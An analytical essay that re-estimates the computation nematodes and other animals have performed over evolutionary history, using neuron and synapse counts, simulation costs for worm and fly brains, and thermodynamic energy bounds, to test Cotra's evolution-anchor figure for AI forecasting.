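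Ray's low bound and Cotra's inputs give almost the same number of neuron-years, partly because differences in their assumptions happen to offset each other. Ray assumes fewer nematodes but includes arthropods and fish, and counts 470 million years, whereas Cotra's rounded figure of 10^16 seconds is only 317 million years. Ray's two bounds differ by a factor of about six, while raising the rate from 33 to 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron multiplies the computation estimate for either bound by 30.

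## How many operations per second a nematode performs

Cotra gives every nematode 10,000 FLOP/s. This is easiest to check against *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons have been fully mapped. It seems fairly typical, since BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* gives under 300 for small nematodes and rotifers. People who convert a nervous system into FLOP/s usually either count the signals that cross its synapses or estimate the computation needed to simulate its neurons. Both methods come from work on the human brain.

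### Counting signals

To count signals, we multiply three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in a human brain. Older estimates often assume that each synapse receives around 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes take so much energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At Carlsmith's rates, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.

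Each signal takes at least one operation, to add the synapse's weight, and Carlsmith allows up to 100. The effect of a real signal rises and fades over several milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar had earlier estimated that reproducing this takes 40 operations. Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with a best guess of about 10^15.

This method counts no operations for a synapse while it is silent. Updating every synapse once a millisecond instead would take 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, each requiring at least one operation. The program also has to compute when each neuron fires. A brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simple model recalculates each neuron's voltage 1,000 times a second, far more often than the neuron fires. At 5 to 13 operations per update, 10^11 neurons require 0.5 to 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about as much as the synapses do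 in the central estimate.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the same range covers learning and that other kinds of signalling add little, though some experts consulted for the report were more sceptical. A different approach gives some support. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10^9 calculations per second to do the work of the retina, which scaled up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

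### Pricing a simulation

The other method counts the operations needed to run a model of a neuron. Its best-known source is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom for the Future of Humanity Institute. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces three of the roadmap's totals for a human brain: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that also follows their chemistry. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the necessary level of detail was between the first and last of these models.

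Carlsmith considers these figures very rough and points out that the lowest doesn't seem to follow the roadmap's method. Multiplying the roadmap's 10^15 synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second gives 10^19, not 10^18.

We can't scale these totals down to a worm by counting neurons, because human neurons have so many more synapses. It is better to start with the cost of a single neuron. Shulman and Bostrom took their costs from the same roadmap, and multiplying them by 302 gives these figures for a worm:

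| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as one unit | 1 to 10 | 300 to 3,000 |
| Extremely simple single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^5 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 3.6 × 10^8 |
| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 3.6 × 10^11 to 3.6 × 10^12 |

Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s is between the first two rows, so it is too little for any of the models that simulate the worm's neurons one by one. Treating groups of neurons as one unit makes much less sense in a worm, where biologists can tell nearly every neuron apart and many have distinct jobs, though it might work in a large brain, where thousands of neurons do similar jobs.

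Even the figure in the second row may be too low. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that the simplest spiking neuron model takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s. For 302 neurons, that is 1.2 × 10^6 to 1.2 × 10^7 FLOP/s.

### Worm synapses and human synapses

The signal-counting method requires the number of connections in the worm's nervous system. The original 1986 map, which combined several worms, had about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current flow directly between cells. *Functional Connectomics from Data* (2017) uses a later version with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, for a total of 7,283 connections. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives about 6,200 synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues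 cite studies in which as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections varied from one worm to another. But the total is certainly several thousand, which is accurate enough here.

The table compares Cotra's worm with Carlsmith's human brain, using the 2017 count for the worm and 86 billion neurons for the human.

| | Worm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Connections per neuron | 24 | 1,200 to 12,000 |
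| FLOP/s for the whole animal | 10^4 | 10^15 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 33 | 12,000 |
| FLOP/s per connection | 1.4 | 1 to 10 |

These estimates assign about 350 times as much computation to a human neuron as to a worm neuron. Human neurons have more synapses, which explains most or all of this difference. If the human brain has close to 10^15 synapses, each performs about 1 FLOP/s, nearly the same rate as in the worm. If it has only 10^14, each performs 10 FLOP/s, and the same rate would give the worm about 73,000 FLOP/s. Using the human rate per synapse therefore supports a figure for the worm between 7,000 and 73,000 FLOP/s.

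A worm's synapse isn't obviously simpler than a human's, which is one reason to treat them equally. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its receiving side has about half as many proteins as a mammal's, even though the worm has so few neurons. The bigger problem with treating them equally is that the human figure is based on synapses being silent most of the time, with one spike per second or fewer, and most worm neurons don't spike at all.

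### Signals without spikes

Most worm neurons use graded signals. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the signal they pass on grows or shrinks with it. Some sensory neurons and some motor neurons involved in defecation fire spikes, but biologists don't yet know how often in natural conditions. *Low-dimensional functionality of complex network dynamics* (2013) notes that standard spiking models don't seem to fit the worm's neurons, and uses equations for graded voltages instead.

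Graded signals have no separate events to count, so the computer has to keep updating every connection, and the number of operations depends on how often it does so. *The role of multistability and transient trajectories in networked dynamical systems* (2015), which models the worm's whole network in this way, lists 100 milliseconds for the leakage of charge through a neuron's membrane. Steps of 10 milliseconds should be short enough to follow a voltage changing at that speed.

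At each step, the program has to find the difference between two voltages, multiply it by the strength of the connection and by how active the synapse is, and add the result to the receiving neuron's total. That is about four operations, so the connections take

7,283 connections × 4 operations × 100 steps per second ≈ 2.9 × 10^6 FLOP/s

Updating the 302 neurons should add fewer than a million operations per second. If some currents change much faster than the leak, the time steps would have to be shorter, and the number of operations per second would rise in proportion.

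This is about 300 times Cotra's figure. It's also within the range for 302 simple spiking neurons, but only by coincidence, because that model's operations are for neurons and this one's are for connections.

The time steps could also be longer. Worms are slow, so a model that only had to reproduce their behaviour might not need to follow every small change in voltage. One operation per connection every 0.7 seconds would come to almost exactly 10,000 FLOP/s. One update every ten seconds, which Carlsmith's slowest firing rate would imply, seems too slow to control crawling.

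### Chemicals and single cells

Worm neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and that researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. These signals can take hours to act, but some work within seconds. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring map predicted, partly because of signalling outside synapses. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap reports that the worm also uses protons as a signal during defecation.

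None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed include neuropeptides. To get a rough idea of their cost, suppose a program kept track of the concentration of each of 300 peptides at each of 302 neurons, and updated it once a second with two operations. This would take

300 × 302 × 2 ≈ 1.8 × 10^5 FLOP/s

which is 18 times Cotra's figure for the whole worm. It's probably too generous, since a neuron only needs updates for the peptides it can detect. But even slow chemistry may cost more than 10,000 FLOP/s.

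A single neuron may also do several things at once. Experiments with light have found worm neurons that store a memory of a chemical and others that control more than one behaviour. If different parts of a neuron process signals separately, a model with one voltage per neuron omits some of that processing.

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy lists artificial neural networks that predict the output of individual vertebrate neurons very well but use 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the worm's 302 neurons would need 3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. There is no evidence that worm neurons need that much, and the networks may well be an inefficient way to imitate even vertebrate neurons.

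### What simulated worms can do

No simulation yet matches a real worm in every way, but several reproduce parts of what it does.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated a worm that can move in basic ways. The simulated neurons drive the body but receive no feedback from it. Researchers have recorded the electrical activity of only a few of the real worm's ion channels, so the project fills many of the gaps with values from other animals.

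BAAIWorm adds the missing feedback. Lei Ma's team published it in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model has 136 of the worm's neurons, each with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than 2 micrometres long. The team checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, then adjusted the connections until the model's neurons tended to be active together in the same combinations as in recordings of live worms. The simulated worm has 96 muscles and zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does.

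Zanichelli and colleagues don't give the model's running cost, but we can estimate it. A neuron with 200 micrometres of fibre, which is an assumed length, needs at least 100 compartments. If each costs as much as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the total is

136 neurons × 100 compartments × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s

A model of all 302 neurons would take about 3.6 × 10^10 operations per second. Including more ion channels could multiply this several times, since the Hodgkin–Huxley model has only sodium, potassium and leak currents.

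When the team removed the neurons' fibres or the connections between neurons from the model, its activity changed and the simulated worm had trouble moving forward. This shows that BAAIWorm relies on these parts, but not that a real worm's behaviour needs so much detail, because the team didn't test whether a simpler model could be adjusted to crawl equally well.

Reproducing one behaviour is weak evidence about how much detail a simulation needs, because a model with enough adjustable values can produce the right movement through a different mechanism from the worm's. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes an earlier project that used machine learning to find values for each neuron that made a simulated worm respond to a poke like a real one.

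*Syn2Logic* (2026) uses much simpler neurons. It turns a network of all 302 neurons into a chip design and compares the result with ordinary software that advances the network in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. If each neuron takes 5 to 13 operations per step, the neurons require 1.5 × 10^7 to 3.9 × 10^7 FLOP/s. Updating 7,283 connections at four operations each per step adds 2.9 × 10^8 FLOP/s. The chip design uses fixed-point arithmetic, so it performs no floating-point operations.

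The firing rates in the chip design and the software have a correlation of 0.9967, but this compares one simulation with another. Both simulations give every neuron the same constant input and make every neuron spike, although most real worm neurons don't spike.

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes a simulation of the worm on Loihi 2, an Intel chip for simulating neurons. Such chips reduce computation by working mainly when a spike arrives. This helps a lot in a brain whose neurons are usually silent, but probably less in an animal with graded signals.

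In 2024, Simeon and colleagues took a different approach, training artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the biology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the networks can predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, in steps of roughly 0.7 seconds. To predict 180 steps ahead, they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The other simulations are also limited mainly by data. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single modern graphics chip could simulate the whole worm with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron. Simulating the neurons in such a model would take about 1.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s.

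### Three figures for one worm

The table gives a low, middle and high figure for one worm. The totals keep Cotra's 10^21 nematodes and 10^16 seconds.

| | What the computer reproduces | FLOP/s per worm | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About one operation per connection per second | 10^4 | 10^41 |
| Middle | Graded voltages, updated 100 times a second | 3 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^43 |
| High | Ion channels in many parts of each neuron | 10^10 | 10^47 |

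Cotra's figure, the low one, could be right if only slow changes in the worm's activity matter, which the simulations don't rule out. The middle figure seems a better guess for a program that has to track each neuron's activity, although it leaves out neuropeptides and depends on an assumed step length.

The high figure is slightly below the estimate for BAAIWorm and a million times the low figure. Carlsmith thinks the human brain is less than 10% likely to need more than 10^21 FLOP/s, which is also a million times his best guess. By that comparison, a worm probably needs less than 10^10 FLOP/s.

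The middle figure gives each worm neuron about 10,000 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the 12,000 for a human neuron, even though the human neuron has at least 50 times as many connections. This is because Carlsmith's method counts no operations for a synapse while it is silent, whereas a graded connection always needs updating. If we updated human synapses as we do graded connections, at 400 FLOP/s each, the human brain would need 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15.

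## Insects, fish and mammals, and which group dominates

Cotra's total assumes that the average animal is a nematode. Nematodes are by far the most numerous animals, but a fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as a nematode, and even a small fish has at least 15,000 times as many. The assumption works only if nematodes' numbers outweigh these differences. Cotra compared nematodes only with people, but biologists have now counted neurons or mapped brains in enough other animals to fill in most of the gap between the two, though some of the figures are still guesses.

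### Flies and other insects

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has the best-mapped brain of any insect. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a connectome, or wiring map, of one adult female's brain. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images of thin slices, and an online community called FlyWire corrected the mistakes. The map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses.

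That is about 390 synapses per neuron, but the whole brain has around 130 million synapses, or 930 per neuron. The smaller number includes only synapses between two reconstructed neurons. One sending site in a fly often faces several receiving cells, and FlyWire counts each pair as a separate synapse.

A newer map, of a male fly, includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. That is about 750 connections per neuron, which is between the two figures for the female.

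The number of neurons is slightly uncertain too. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reports 199,380 neurons per fly brain, 43% more than in the FlyWire map, and between 218,000 and 226,000 in three species of mosquito. The fly count came from breaking brains down into loose cell nuclei and counting samples of the suspension.

Differences between species are much larger. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a housefly's brain has about 340,000 neurons, a honeybee's 810,000 and a cockroach's 1.2 million. The smallest wasps and beetles are no bigger than an amoeba and have 10,000 brain cells or fewer, yet they can fly, mate and search for hosts.

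The estimate for mites and springtails is the weakest in the comparison because it relies on Tomasik's guess of 5,800 neurons per animal, based on body size. Small animals tend to have large brains for their size, so the true number could be higher, but many mites are smaller than springtails and may have fewer neurons. Soil arthropods would need an average of about 16,000 neurons each to have more in total than the world's nematodes.

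Nobody has mapped a springtail's synapses either. A newly hatched fly larva may be the best substitute, because its small brain already controls a moving, feeding animal. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that it has 3,000 neurons and 500,000 synapses, or about 170 synapses per neuron.

### The cost of simulating a fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a simulation of 127,400 simple spiking neurons. The map supplies the strength of each connection, and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The team adjusted only one value, the size of the voltage change that a single synapse causes.

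When the team made the simulated sugar-tasting neurons fire, the activity reached a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with the connection strengths shuffled. The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

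These are good results for such simple neurons, but the team tested the model only on feeding and antennal grooming. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting one at rest has no effect. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

We can estimate what such a model costs to run. If the program updates each neuron a thousand times a second, with 5 to 13 operations per update, it needs

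127,400 neurons × 1,000 updates per second × 5 to 13 operations ≈ 0.6 to 1.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s

The synapses add much less. Even a strong sugar signal makes only 455 neurons fire, and if every neuron fired once a second, the 50 million connections would need about 5 × 10^7 FLOP/s at one operation per signal. The computation this kind of program needs therefore depends mainly on the number of neurons, whereas Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain depends mostly on the number of synapses. Which animals have done the most computing depends on which of these two methods is used.

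### Fish

The only vertebrate brain mapped almost completely is that of a larval zebrafish. In *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues (2025) imaged a fish seven days after fertilisation and found about 187,000 cells. They classed at least 116,000 as neurons because each had at least one detectable synapse. Their software detected 29.5 million synapses from axons to dendrites (the branches that receive most signals) and another 9.5 million between axons. That is about 250 synapses per neuron, or 340 if we include those between axons. About 15% of the detections are probably false and the neuron count is a minimum, so the real average could be lower.

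A second map, Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, is in progress and covers a six-day-old larva with about 140,000 neurons. The team recorded the larva's brain activity before slicing it. Checking the map by hand will take about 35 person-years.

Adult fish have far more neurons than larvae. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) reports brain cell counts for 11 species. An adult zebrafish has 8.9 million brain cells, including cells that aren't neurons. If the proportion of neurons is the same as in the larva, about 5.5 million of them are neurons, close to the 5 million that Georgia Ray used for small fish in the Eukaryote Writes Blog study.

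The total also depends heavily on the size of the fish. In Estienne and colleagues' counts, a half-gram medaka has 6.7 million brain cells and a 177 g trout has 101 million, so the medaka has 24 times as many per gram. The ocean's 10 billion tonnes of fish would have 1.4 × 10^23 brain cells if they were all like medaka, but only 6 × 10^21 if they were all like trout.

The number of neurons varies even within a species. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* (Teles, Melo and colleagues, 2025) reports that tilapia raised in less crowded tanks grew larger and had more neurons than tilapia of the same age raised in more crowded tanks.

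A common rough estimate of 10^15 fish with 10^7 neurons each gives 10^22 neurons, near the low end of the range above. If 10^15 fish weigh 10 billion tonnes in total, they average 10 g each, and in Estienne and colleagues' data, fish of about that size had tens of millions of brain cells.

### Mice and other mammals

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain, so the number of synapses per neuron has to be estimated from samples. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a block of tissue with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports about 60,000 excitatory neurons in the same block. Dividing the synapses among all the cells gives 2,500 each, which is too low because many of the cells aren't neurons. Dividing them among only the excitatory neurons gives 8,300,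 which is too high because it leaves out the inhibitory neurons.

The average number of synapses per neuron across a mouse's whole brain is probably near the bottom of this range. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020) found in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* that synapses are much sparser in the cerebellum, which holds most of a mouse's neurons, than in the cortex. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* multiplies a density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre by the volume of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and gets 89 billion synapses. Divided among the roughly 70 million neurons in the whole brain, the neocortex's synapses alone come to about 1,300 per neuron. Santuy and colleagues' minimum densities for one part of the cortex are about twice the 0.72 used in that calculation, so 2,500 synapses per neuron is a reasonable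 guess for the whole brain.

### The sum, group by group

The table combines these figures with the standing populations. The entry for larger arthropods other than ants is based on the assumptions that they and ants together make up 1% of soil arthropods, and that they have brains like a fruit fly's. Ray's study is the source for both the copepod figure of 400 neurons, which comes from a single count of a larva, and the bird figure, which comes from a great tit. For wild mammals, the table uses 2 × 10^8 neurons per animal, which is between the figures for a mouse and a rabbit. It uses the same number of synapses per neuron for birds as for mammals, and the same number for copepods as for a fly larva.

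The first column of results uses 33 FLOP/s per neuron, and the second uses 1.4 FLOP/s per synapse. Both rates work out to about 10,000 FLOP/s for a worm, which matches Cotra's estimate, so the two columns differ only in how they scale up from a worm to other animals. The last column shows Cotra's own figures, which are based on 10^21 nematodes and seven billion people.

| Animals | Alive at one time | Neurons each | Synapses per neuron | FLOP/s, equal per neuron | FLOP/s, equal per synapse | FLOP/s, Cotra |
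|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 5.3 × 10^20 | 302 | 24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 5,800 | 170 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | |
| Ants | 5 × 10^16 | 250,000 | 750 | 4 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^25 | |
| Other larger soil arthropods | 5 × 10^16 | 140,000 | 750 | 2 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^24 | |
| Fish | 10^15 | 10^7 | 300 | 3 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^24 | |
| Copepods | 10^19 | 400 | 170 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | |
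| People today | 8 × 10^9 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 12,000 | 2 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Birds | 10^11 | 2.3 × 10^8 | 2,500 | 8 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^22 | |
| Wild mammals | 10^11 | 2 × 10^8 | 2,500 | 7 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^22 | |

If every neuron computes at the same rate, nematodes do 63% of all the computing, mites and springtails do most of the rest, and people do about 0.3%.

If all synapses compute at the same rate, nematodes drop to fifth place. Mites and springtails come first, closely followed by ants and people, and land arthropods together do about six times as much computation as nematodes. Ants rise the most because each has roughly 190 million synapses, if its neurons are like a fly's, compared with about 7,000 in a nematode.

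The exact order in this column is unreliable. The figure for people uses 10^15 synapses per brain, but 10^14 is equally compatible with the evidence and would put people below fish. If a springtail's neurons had only 24 synapses each, like a worm's, mites and springtails would drop to 2 × 10^24 FLOP/s, below nematodes. If larger arthropods were 5% of the total instead of 1%, those other than ants would rise to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP/s, far above every other group.

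The amount of computation per synapse may also differ between animals. Dorkenwald and colleagues report 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre in the fly brain and less than one in mammalian cortex, so the fly's synapses are probably smaller. If smaller synapses do less computation, using the same rate for every synapse overstates insects' computation relative to mammals'.

### Fish neurons at the human rate

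A fish is a vertebrate, so we might give its neurons the human rate of 12,000 FLOP/s instead of the worm's 33:

10^22 neurons × 12,000 FLOP/s ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP/s

This is more than ten times Cotra's figure for all nematodes. Under these assumptions, fish would dominate the history of neural computation, and the evolution anchor would be at least 10^42 FLOP.

But the human rate per neuron reflects the 1,200 to 12,000 synapses on each human neuron, and the neurons in Petkova and colleagues' larva have only about 300. At the human rate per synapse, 1 to 10 FLOP/s, a fish neuron performs 300 to 3,000 FLOP/s, and all fish together perform 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. Nematodes perform 4 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 at the same rate per synapse, so fish lose their tenfold lead and the two groups are about equal.

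The larva is an imperfect guide to adult fish because it was only a week old, it had about a fiftieth as many neurons as an adult, and many of its neurons had probably not finished growing. If adult fish neurons have 1,000 synapses each, fish do about three times as much computing as nematodes. The number of fish neurons is just as uncertain. If it is 10^23 instead of 10^22, fish do roughly ten times as much computing as nematodes, even with as few synapses per neuron as the larva. A connectome of an adult fish would settle the number of synapses per neuron but not the total number of neurons, which depends on how many of the ocean's fish are tiny.

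### Whether the other animals are a rounding error

Scott Alexander's joke that Cotra had treated all animals except nematodes as a rounding error is fair if every neuron counts equally. The whole table then totals 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10^25 Cotra assigned to nematodes alone, because Cotra assumed about twice as many worms.

If every synapse counts equally, nematodes do only 12% of the computing, even without people, who have existed too briefly to affect the historical total much. All animals except people then do about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP/s, which would raise Cotra's total to 4.5 × 10^41 FLOP. The highest estimate for fish neurons, 1.4 × 10^23, would raise it to about 10^42.

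The equal rate per synapse seems the better assumption. A neuron with 750 inputs has more to combine than one with 24, so there seems little reason to count them the same. But the simulation by Shiu and colleagues gives reason for doubt, because nearly all its operations go to updating neurons. Such programs need as much computation for a worm's neuron as for an ant's, and counting this way puts nematodes back in the lead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics chip could simulate either a worm or a fly, while a mouse would need a small cluster of chips.

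Graded signals could also put nematodes first. At 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s per worm, all nematodes together need 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP/s, far more than any other group in the table. Nematodes lead only if we assume that other animals' synapses need no computation while silent. Some insect neurons also signal without spikes. If we updated every synapse in every animal at the same rate, the ranking would return to the one for equal rates per synapse, with all the numbers about 300 times higher.

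Nematodes therefore give a tolerable estimate of the total computation, even though they represent the average animal poorly. Replacing them with the full list changes Cotra's figure by less than a factor of five in most versions, and by a factor of about ten if small fish are as numerous as in the highest estimate. Most soil arthropods have also been on land for about as long as soil nematodes, so adding them doesn't require a different length of time.

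### Why large brains add so little

A wild mammal has hundreds of thousands of times as many neurons as a nematode, but there are about five billion nematodes for every wild mammal, so nematodes have about 8,000 times as many neurons in total. For wild mammals to match nematodes in total computation, each mammal neuron would have to do about 8,000 times as much computing as a nematode neuron. Even a human neuron does only about 350 times as much.

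At the human rate of 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which is high for a mouse, today's wild mammals would do 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Over the roughly 200 million years that mammals have existed, that would add up to 1.5 × 10^39 FLOP, or 1.5% of Cotra's total. Some estimates of the number of wild mammals are up to ten times higher than the one used here, but the earliest mammals had small brains and probably smaller populations.

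People are an exception only in the present, because their population has been in the billions for only about two centuries. Farm animals don't change the picture, since Ray's study gives chickens, pigs, cattle, goats and honeybees together about 2% as many neurons as people. With Ray's 107 billion people living 30 years each, all human brains in history have done

1.07 × 10^11 people × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 10^35 FLOP

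which is a millionth of Cotra's total. Today's eight billion people would need about 400 million years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

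## Checking the total against the energy available

All the estimates so far start by counting animals or neurons. Energy gives a way to check them without a census, because nervous systems need energy to work. If we know how much energy was available and how many operations each joule can power, we can multiply the two:

total FLOP = energy in joules × FLOP per joule

Multiplying the energy that reached nervous systems by the computation they could do per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in a second) gives a figure to check the total against. This figure is an upper limit if both factors are as high as possible, and an estimate if both are realistic. Physicists know the Earth's supply of sunlight quite accurately, so most of the difficulty lies in deciding how much of it reached nervous systems and how much computation they could do with each joule.

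### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always has a cost in energy. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit can be a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it can only be a 0. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the number of possible physical states to shrink overall, so the surroundings must gain at least as many as the memory loses. They gain them by absorbing heat. The minimum heat per bit is the Landauer limit:

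E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, the value given in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023).

Actual computers use far more energy than the theoretical limit. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) puts that limit at about 10^-19 joules for a 32-bit FLOP, roughly the energy needed to erase each bit of the result once. The latest chips use about 10^-11 joules, a hundred million times as much. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) calls the limit "almost useless" for analysing real computers, because a machine can reach it only if nothing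 constrains how it carries out the computation.

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy applies the limit to the human brain. At 20 watts and 310 kelvin, a brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This doesn't strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because a computation doesn't have to erase anything. Ordinary multiplication, for example, keeps only the product. If a machine also kept one nonzero input, it could recover the other by division, so no information would be lost and the limit wouldn't apply.

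Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, mainly because the brain's parts use so much energy. A single spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that the brain would need at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, which gives a limit of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

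### Erdil's budget for the whole Earth

Ege Erdil treated the entire planet as a computer. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he started with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which matches the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight in that time. They describe the figure as the difference between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it radiates, but that difference is close to zero.

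Erdil first used a temperature of 3 kelvin, about that of empty space, where erasing a bit takes only 2.87 × 10^-23 joules:

4 × 10^24 joules ÷ 2.87 × 10^-23 joules per bit ≈ 1.4 × 10^47 bits a year

He then made four corrections:

| Reason | Divide by |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP takes many bit erasures | 100 to 1,000 |
| Physical systems use more energy than the Landauer limit | 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution | 100 to 1,000 |
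| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 100 |

Together these divide the total by 10^10 to 10^13, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil used 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. He describes this as "sufficiently big to be safe" in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, so he meant it as a generous upper bound rather than a best guess.

The temperature correction only undoes the choice of 3 kelvin. The first two corrections are rough but give a reasonable result. Carlsmith cites an estimate that efficient digital circuits erase 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, which is 128 bits for 4-bit numbers and 512 for 8-bit ones. Erdil's range covers both, though a 32-bit multiplication would erase about 8,000. With both corrections, each FLOP uses 10^6 to 10^8 times the Landauer limit. A human brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses about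 7 × 10^6 times the limit, within that range.

One commenter on Erdil's post objects to comparing brains with the Landauer limit for a single bit, arguing that switching a bit reliably takes about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, over 50 times the limit, and that moving signals along wires takes more. If so, much of the gap between real machines and the limit is unavoidable. But Erdil's estimate depends only on the size of the gap, so the objection doesn't change it much.

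### Ahuja and Schmidt's estimates

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter upper bound than Erdil's. In their 2023 draft, they kept the idea of an energy budget for the Earth but replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human being. They did this in two ways, which they call the brain energy approach and the caloric approach in their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*.

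The brain energy approach divides the brain's computation by its power:

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

The caloric approach uses the energy in all the food a person eats. The published results fit a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 97 watts, which gives about 10^13 FLOP per joule. The two differ by a factor of five because the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Multiplying each efficiency by the energy budget gives the total. The draft reports these results, in FLOP:

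| Approach | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6.19 × 10^35 | 6.19 × 10^41 | 6.19 × 10^46 |
| Caloric | 1.79 × 10^35 | 1.79 × 10^37 | 1.67 × 10^40 |
| Brain energy | 1.73 × 10^36 | 8.67 × 10^37 | 6.07 × 10^40 |

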